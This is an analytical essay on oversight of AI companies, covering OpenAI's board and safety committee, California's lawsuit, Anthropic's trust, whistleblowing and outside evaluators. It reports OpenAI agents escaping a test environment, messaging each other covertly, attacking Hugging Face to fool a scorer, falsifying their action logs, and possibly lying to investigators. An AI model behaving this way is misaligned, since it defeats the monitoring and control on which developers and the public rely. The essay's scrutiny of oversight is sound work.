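On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. Few people have stronger safety credentials. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the use of human feedback to train language models, and later founded an alignment research group. He was a technology adviser to the US government when OpenAI appointed him. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano would also attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

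Christiano's appointment came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and amid reports of similar incidents. The timing would have suited a company that wanted reputational cover, but also one that had just discovered its oversight was inadequate. OpenAI also needed another director because its agreements with the two states gave it until late October to find a second person who served only on the Foundation's board. Christiano appears to fill that place, but OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone much less likely to criticise it.

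In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. His subjective estimates were 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He reasoned in part that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, and that progress could become extremely fast as they built better and better systems. He also worried that because developers train agents to maximize reward, the agents might seek power and conceal what they are doing. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

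He also tried to stop people from being reassured by his joining. He wrote that it was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Someone who followed this advice would not think better of OpenAI for appointing him until something observable changed.

Not everyone will read the statement, and its frankness could reassure those who do. They may assume that someone this frank on his first day will speak up if he later sees something alarming. But board confidentiality could prevent him from saying that he was losing an argument about a launch. He also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members, the board and the company's leaders took these issues. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot verify it, so by his own standard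 they should give it little weight.

His list of what developers can do on their own is more useful for judging him and OpenAI. It includes slowing development when necessary, sharing evidence about risks and how well safeguards work, and helping to establish common standards. Outsiders can check most of this. If after a year OpenAI has published more evidence about risks and safeguards than it used to, his appointment may have contributed, but if it has published less, the public will have reason to doubt either his influence or his judgement in staying.

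Karnofsky brought money to a small laboratory and joined it when its direction was still open. Christiano is joining one of the world's largest AI companies, where a month's delay can affect billions of dollars, but he sits on a committee with a specific power to cause such a delay, which Karnofsky never had. Christiano's access is less secure than Kolter's, because the California agreement guarantees only Kolter, as chair, a place at the company's board meetings.

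His work for the government raises a different conflict. American law generally bars federal employees from taking part in government decisions that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. An adviser covered by this rule has to recuse himself from government matters involving OpenAI. Recusal prevents him from favouring the company in an official role, but other officials may still feel reassured because a colleague they respect is on the board. The government also loses his advice about one of the companies he knows best.

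Early reactions focused on his warning. The headline on Raj's report was that an OpenAI director thought the company was not doing enough. A pseudonymous commenter on the statement agreed with his standard but argued that oversight also needed explicit conditions for stopping work, independent access to evidence and protection for dissenters.

The most striking use of the statement is in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which attributes to "current and former employees" a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The full sentence it quotes matches Christiano's word for word. If OpenAI hoped Christiano's appointment would soften the state's view of the company, it had the opposite effect, because it gave the attorney general a quotation.

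### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, less than 13 months after signing the agreement with OpenAI, Bonta sued it in San Francisco. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) records that a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups had asked him in May to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial. The suit concerns how OpenAI tests its models and what it has told the public about that testing, not the restructuring. None of the allegations has yet been proved.

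According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its experimental models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading, that the company broke its own internal policies, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they reached Hugging Face. He blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control, which could range from a stray web request to an intrusion.

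California bases its case against OpenAI on laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

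OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had responded to the attack extensively and transparently, publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention when agents misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

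Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. That is a good argument for treating the companies alike, but it does not refute the charge that OpenAI's description of its safeguards was false. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors meant to read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved in the attack. A court can examine whether OpenAI's earlier statements had led people to expect that the monitors would run on them.

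The suit also bears on how much anyone can learn from OpenAI. The 2025 agreement entitled Bonta's office to quarterly meetings with senior people at OpenAI and to timely information about its operations. Bonta served a subpoena in September 2026 and now alleges that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports this allegation. Pusateri's reply implies that OpenAI has cooperated. A company may be more guarded with a prosecutor than with its own directors, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about the SSC. Still, if a state with subpoena powers cannot get a full list of incidents, that raises the question of whether Kolter and his colleagues have one.

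Bonta sued both OpenAI and the Foundation, which was supposed to hold the company to its mission, in a case about whether OpenAI endangered the public. The 2025 concessions may have reassured Bonta for a time, but they did not stop him from investigating.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no equivalent of the SSC's written power over releases. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the design Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. The number of directors they could elect was to grow from one to a majority, or three of five, as time passed and the company raised more money. The shares also entitle them to advance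 notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

By July 2026, the trust had appointed a majority of the board, according to Yoshino and Lemos, who called the trust "genuinely innovative" but are otherwise critical of it. One of its appointees was Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, so the trustees have not chosen only safety researchers. A director with his experience may be better than a scientist at resisting a chief executive, but has less background for judging whether a model is dangerous.

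Stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic described this as a failsafe, because the trust was an experiment and might have flaws. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. This is a reasonable precaution, since a badly designed trust that nobody could amend might do serious damage, perhaps by falling into the hands of a faction. It also means that the threshold limits the trust's power. Suppose the founders hold 20% of the votes. If changing the trust takes 85%, investors can't overrule the trustees unless some founders join them. If it takes 70%, investors can overrule the trustees on their own.

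Outsiders cannot tell which of these is closer to the truth. When Yoshino and Lemos wrote, the trust's governing agreement was not public. They described the stockholders' override as "little-understood" and complained that the trust operates in "near-total opacity". The planned stock-market listing may help, because a company selling shares to the public normally has to explain who can elect its directors.

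There is also little public evidence of what the trustees have changed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had called for the board to consult the trust before amending the policy, so the trustees presumably had a chance to comment before the company dropped its promise to pause, in February 2026. No objection from them has become public. If they agreed with the change, they could have explained why, and their reasons would have been worth more than management's because they hold no shares in the company.

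Anthropic's leaders can fairly say that they gave up more control than most founders do. Dario Amodei has presented the trust as an example of accountability while arguing that the industry should go further. The founders set it up voluntarily, whereas OpenAI made its strongest commitments in a negotiation with regulators. But a voluntary arrangement also lacks an outside enforcer. California can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the 2025 agreement, while Anthropic says that its trust can be enforced by the company itself and by sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders.

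### What each body could stop tomorrow

Suppose that the night before a company plans to release a new model, a test shows the model helping users build a biological weapon.

| What someone wants to stop | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's release | Can halt it directly | Cannot halt it; the directors it appointed could vote to |
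| A training run | Can probably require changes, but the public agreement does not expressly mention stopping one | Cannot; its directors could |
| A chief executive who ignores safety warnings | Cannot dismiss him; the Foundation's full board can replace the company's directors, who can | Can elect and remove directors, who can dismiss him |
| A reduction of its own powers | Cannot prevent the Foundation's board from making one, though California must have advance notice | Cannot prevent one if enough stockholders agree |

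In this emergency, OpenAI's committee is the better safeguard, provided someone calls Kolter tonight. He and his colleagues would not have to persuade the company's board, and the law would forbid them to consider the cost to shareholders. Anthropic's trustees could only urge the directors they had appointed to act. Those directors would hold a majority and could order a delay, but they would have to weigh the cost to shareholders. With a danger this plain, they would probably reach the same decision as OpenAI's committee.

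The trust is better suited to problems that develop slowly. If management shortens the tests over two years and stops replacing safety staff who leave, a committee that reviews one model at a time may find each launch barely acceptable. The trustees could respond by electing different directors, and they do not sit on the board they would be judging. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar power over the company's board, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board and would have to use the power against themselves.

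Either body could win the formal vote and still face a staff revolt, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. A committee that delays one model for a month and explains why to the engineers asks much less of staff than a board that dismisses their chief executive without explanation. Frequent small interventions may therefore be easier to sustain than one large one, and they would also get managers used to being refused. Kolter's two requested delays, if they were substantial, are the closest public example of such interventions.

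## What insiders are free to say: confidentiality, dismissal and resignation

Outsiders could learn little from Zico Kolter's refusal in 2025 to say whether his committee had ever held back a model. Silence from an AI company's employees is reassuring only if an employee who saw a serious problem could speak publicly and would be willing to. People often assume that, with hundreds of conscientious people working on safety at these companies, one of them would speak up if something were badly wrong.

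### How much silence is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's practices are unsafe. She assumes that insiders never object publicly when practices are safe, and that they object 60% of the time when practices are unsafe. Out of 1,000 companies like this one, 300 have unsafe practices, and insiders object at 180 of those. The other 120 stay quiet, as do all 700 safe companies. If she has heard no objection, the chance that this company is unsafe is therefore

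120 / (120 + 700) ≈ 15%.

Silence has halved her estimate, and rightly so. But suppose that confidentiality agreements cut the chance of an objection to 5%. Insiders then speak out at only 15 of the 300 unsafe companies, and the chance becomes

285 / (285 + 700) ≈ 29%.

Now the silence provides almost no evidence. If she doesn't know about the agreements, she will still arrive at 15%, about half the correct figure, even though nobody has told her anything false.

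A problem can be likely to become public even if no one who knows about it is especially brave. If 50 people know and each independently has a 2% chance of going public, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If each person's chance falls to 0.1%, the figure drops to about 5%. In practice, their decisions are linked because the same contract binds all of them and one colleague's dismissal can frighten the rest, so a whole workforce can fall silent quite suddenly.

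A lack of public complaints from employees can be misleading, as it was at OpenAI. Months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that it was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who relied on the New York Times. The warnings appear to have become public only after the attack.

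### Contracts, shares and friends

Almost everyone who works at an AI company has a duty to keep its unpublished information confidential, including test results, model designs and launch plans. An employee may be free to say she disagrees with the company's priorities, but not to share the evidence that would persuade others. Her warning then sounds vague, and the company can dismiss it as a difference of opinion.

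A non-disparagement clause forbids a person from criticising the company, even using only public information. A former researcher who has signed one could not write an article calling the company's published safety policy weak. Some clauses also forbid her from mentioning that they exist, so she cannot tell readers why she is silent.

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, after a set period. Someone who resigns in protest gives up any shares that have not vested. While a company is private, even vested shares can be difficult to sell, because the company usually organises the sales and decides who may take part. This can affect even an employee who is not greedy, because she may have a mortgage and the shares may be most of what her family owns.

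Board confidentiality also binds directors, and Helen Toner did not give her account of Sam Altman's dismissal until six months afterward. In such a small field, insiders also have to consider former colleagues and future employers, and no change to a contract would remove that pressure. Some insiders stay quiet for the better reason that they expect to achieve more in private. They may be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether an insider is silent for this reason, out of fear, or because they are content.

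### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024, the week Jan Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. Those who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

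Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that created the power to cancel shares. He may still not have known about it, since chief executives sign many documents that they do not read closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. It also removed the terms from its standard exit papers.

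OpenAI never used the power, but that is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a threat of this kind works best when everyone signs and nobody has to carry it out. While the agreements were in force, OpenAI had silenced most of the critics among its former employees, and the secrecy term kept outsiders from knowing this.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and that some had left it unclear whether the people who signed could disclose those terms. It promised not to enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. The stakes were lower, since a person who declined to sign typically gave up some extra severance pay but kept the shares she had already earned. Defenders of such clauses point out that a former employee with a grievance can speak freely, while the company risks a lawsuit if it replies in detail.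 That is a fair reason for a clause about personal grievances, but a poor one for a clause that also covers catastrophic risks.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all the current OpenAI employees. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked companies to

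- stop forbidding criticism about risks, and stop using people's shares to punish it
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against someone who reveals confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide for herself that the other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. Its critics in Congress were not satisfied, and Senator Warren and Representative Trahan cited the insiders' warnings in a letter to Altman.

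In July 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers disclosed a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, alleging that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, Press Herald (2024) reported. U.S. senators noted in a letter to the company that OpenAI required its suppliers to forbid retaliation and give whistleblowers a way to report concerns, and asked whether OpenAI did the same. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to disclose information to the authorities.

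### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had spent months arguing inside OpenAI about the danger of losing the ability to monitor how AI models reason. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability, and Wang was a co-author. By the summer of 2026, people at several companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer while writing less down.

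The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs, and Balesni and others wrote a similar one at OpenAI. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his version. Greenblatt also worked as a contractor on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was the technical contact. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

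On 1 September The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but the company started looking for the source. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with him to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

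OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, by their own accounts. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She wrote that she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had told the executive immediately when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

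OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, and described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

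On 8 October they published the letter, addressed to board members, the Safety and Security Committee and OpenAI's two other advisory bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also wrote that colleagues no longer knew which activities OpenAI permitted. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (top executives).

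OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed with the recommendations, but none of the bodies the three researchers had written to appears to have answered publicly. The Safety and Security Committee may have looked into the matter privately, and directors have good reason not to discuss individual dismissals. But the committee could have said whether it had examined the case and still disclosed nothing about the three. In a letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but such a letter has no legal force, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any answers.

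### What the public evidence leaves open

The researchers' suspicion that OpenAI was punishing them is reasonable. All three had pressed the company on the same uncomfortable subject. They say they heard different reasons, all given orally, and two of those reasons came close to describing their work. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought the explanations looked like pretexts.

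Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. The Information's story concerned the design of OpenAI's best model, which any company would want to protect. Investigators also questioned other employees. OpenAI had let Balesni argue his case in front of senior colleagues and had chosen Korbak to work with METR, which suggests that it could tolerate both activities. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November.

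OpenAI may be right that it dismissed three people for breaking rules, and the three may also be right that they would still have their jobs if they had avoided outside safety groups. An investigator looking for a leak naturally starts with the people who talk to outsiders most, who at OpenAI include safety researchers, and a close search of anyone's phone and email may turn up broken rules. To find out whether this happened, one would have to know how many other employees used Signal for work or opened messages they should not have, and what happened to them. An independent lawyer could check this and publish a conclusion without revealing secrets.

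OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, later said he had only shown outside researchers a paper of safety ideas, after checking it for sensitive information. He also said he had annoyed management by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his dismissal. Two years later, the company's staff apparently still had no clear answer about what a safety researcher may show to outsiders.

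Even a justified dismissal can make employees' later silence weaker evidence that they have no concerns. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be rational. If employees don't know which rule the three broke, they can be safe only by avoiding everything the three did. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules for contact with evaluators, as Korbak has asked. One of the November agreements sets such a rule. Under it, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

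### Resignations and who writes the letters

Some insiders criticise AI companies publicly when they resign. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X that had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", a line that Nolan (2026) also quotes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and gave up money by leaving two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

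This is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote. Four months is a short time to judge a company, although he had spent three years in total at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His central claim was that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's leaders have said for years that the technology could be catastrophic, so he was not revealing something the company had hidden. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, records that Anthropic's alignment lead echoed his concerns while still in the job. Staff can evidently express general alarm, but this doesn't show that they could disclose a failed test.

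David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He left in 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of his argument, OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, seeing what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. Robinson objected that this method "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted AI companies to build in layers of protection, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

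OpenAI has long argued that no laboratory test can anticipate everything millions of users will do, so a gradual release is the safest way to learn. The disagreement is over how bad the next failure could be. The company can fix a chatbot's rude answer the following week, but Robinson believes that failures are becoming too serious for that. He cited the agents' attack and another model's evasion of its internet restrictions. OpenAI had disclosed both incidents, so readers can weigh them without relying on his reputation.

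Public resignation letters are a biased sample, because people who leave satisfied rarely write them. Suppose 200 safety researchers leave the leading companies over two years and 10 of them publish warnings. If the other 190 were satisfied, 5% of the leavers were worried. If 100 of them shared the concerns but kept quiet to protect their shares or friendships, 55% were worried. The public would read the same 10 warnings whether the true share was 5% or 55%.

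Not every departure from a troubled team is a protest over safety. In August 2024 Fortune listed John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, among the safety researchers who had followed Leike and Ilya Sutskever out. Schulman had written that he was moving to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with an essay in the New York Times. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which has little to do with losing control of AI.

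The earlier calculation assumed that insiders never object when practices are safe. At a company with thousands of employees, somebody may well object even then. If that happens at 10% of safe companies, a public objection raises the estimated chance that practices are unsafe from 30% to 72%. If it happens at half of them, the estimate rises only to 34%. A letter is therefore stronger evidence when it contains something a contented employee could not have written, such as Leike's complaint that his team was short of computing power. Confidentiality agreements discourage employees from disclosing such details.

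### Secrets worth keeping and the protection of the law

AI companies do have secrets they should keep. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by management. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Reuters report, adds that staff had warned the company's leaders and board about overly broad access to internal documents. If a company lost the design of its most capable model, a careless rival or a hostile government could gain the same capabilities. Anthropic protects the same kind of information OpenAI was worried about. When it gave METR's staff access much like an employee's, it excluded model architectures, the internal designs of its models.

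But an insider can often describe a safety problem without giving away the part that needs protecting.

| What the insider knows | Reason for secrecy | What she could reveal with less harm |
|---|---|---|
| A new design makes the model harder to monitor | Rivals could copy the design | How much misbehaviour the monitors now miss |
| A test environment has a hole in it | Attackers could use the hole | That managers have known about it for a month |
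| The model gave instructions for a dangerous virus | The instructions could help a terrorist | That the model failed a biological safety test |
| The safety team had two days to test the model | Little beyond embarrassment | The number of days |

A company has a strong case for dismissing someone who publishes the virus instructions, but a weak one for dismissing someone who reveals the two days. Both disclosures would equally breach a contract that treats all unpublished information as confidential.

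American law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. California has long forbidden employers to punish staff for reporting suspected violations to the government, and the SEC forbids companies to obstruct reports to it. These rules do little for someone who thinks her employer is doing something dangerous but legal. The SEC's rule may matter more once AI companies sell shares to the public, because a false statement about safety could then mislead investors. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower protections have covered reports of breaches of its AI Act.

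California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further for the small group of employees at the most advanced developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly inform their directors of what comes through it.

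Federal legislation could override some of this. Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill that, according to Wiblin, would have cancelled most of the main AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois, though it is unclear whether it would also have cancelled the protection for whistleblowers. After the draft leaked, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws. Wiblin complained that, by working in private, the company had made it very hard for its own staff to object.

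SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Korbak says he raised concerns inside OpenAI for months about losing the ability to monitor agents. If he raised them with his managers, and a court accepted that he reasonably believed there was a catastrophic danger, he would need to show only that his reports contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, to a high standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway. But the law does not list outside evaluators or journalists, so it would probably not protect what he wrote to METR or the proposal Balesni shared with Greenblatt.

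## Outside evaluators and company-funded research

An employee who takes a safety problem to outsiders risks her job and perhaps a lawsuit. An outside evaluator whom the company invites in can study the same problem openly and publish the result. The public could learn more from this than from any safety team or advisory council, but the company decides whether to invite anyone and on what terms.

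### How a test turns into an endorsement

Suppose a company asks a respected evaluator whether its new model could help someone write a computer virus. The evaluator gets the finished model for ten days, finds nothing alarming, and writes an honest report with a page on what it could not test. When the company launches the model, it announces that independent experts tested it before release. That is true, but many readers will assume that the experts approved of the launch, even though nobody asked them about that. The experts also saw no training records, did not study how the company uses the model internally, and had no time to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

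Companies openly want outside tests to build confidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists fostering trust among its aims, along with checking safety claims and finding blind spots. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named several outside testers and said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves it considerable discretion. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". OpenAI deserves some credit for that, but outsiders can much more easily see that a company uses many evaluators than find out whether any of them changed a launch.

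Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI wants assessors to follow include giving the company time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but it also means that the public may learn of a problem only after the company has fixed it, and perhaps after the launch.

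Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks. A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, as OpenAI's agents did, and the danger also depends on how the company monitors it. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, so an evaluator may need the training data to interpret a good score. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which also tests models, gave the example of a model that lets people shut it down. Without the training records, an evaluator cannot tell whether the company trained the model to do well on that particular test.

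### Depending on money and depending on access

An evaluator that AI companies don't pay can still depend on them for access to their models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, takes no payment from companies for its assessments. But it can't assess an unreleased model unless the company grants access, and the company can refuse next time. A harsh report could therefore end the work METR's staff most want to do, even if it lost no money. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that groups without a relationship with the AI companies are often denied full access to models and training data.

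A large company pays the firm that audits its accounts, which gives the firm a reason to please its client. But the law requires the audit, so a company that dislikes one auditor still has to open its books to another. An AI company may face no such requirement, so if it dislikes its evaluator, it could go without one.

If a charity or a common fund paid evaluators, they would no longer need the companies' money, but they would still need the companies' permission to examine their systems. A legal duty to admit an auditor would guarantee access but leave evaluators dependent on company money. Illinois has adopted something close to such a duty. Under a law signed in July 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

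### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a string of data that proves it got in. Some of the agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI announced that METR would assess the models' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

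OpenAI gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt seven questions and a period to cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three investigators explain that it formally began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. They could not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. They also could not question the model behind about 95% of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

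The investigators did get substantial access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but when the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set of transcripts.

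Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to leave messages for one another. Many had unintentionally been given unsolvable tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, whereas The Decoder had described the aim as stealing the answers. The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions and succeeded in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments.

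The three investigators could not read all this themselves, so they relied on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Its analysis tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. In one case it did not make clear that an agent using stolen credentials had acted maliciously. The investigators caught some of the model's errors, expected that others remained, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

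OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside evaluators' report except a general account of its scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30, so the evaluators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the evaluators made corrections and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. According to a notice on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

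Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they worried about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. The pressure they describe came from the need for access. They took no fee, only free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation, worth about $400,000.

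Readers debated the investigation in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post of the findings on the forum LessWrong. One objected to calling the work independent because the investigators' future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. This reader also thought the company had gained publicity without full scrutiny. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice. A third criticized the limits on the investigation but was glad to have more than the company's own account.

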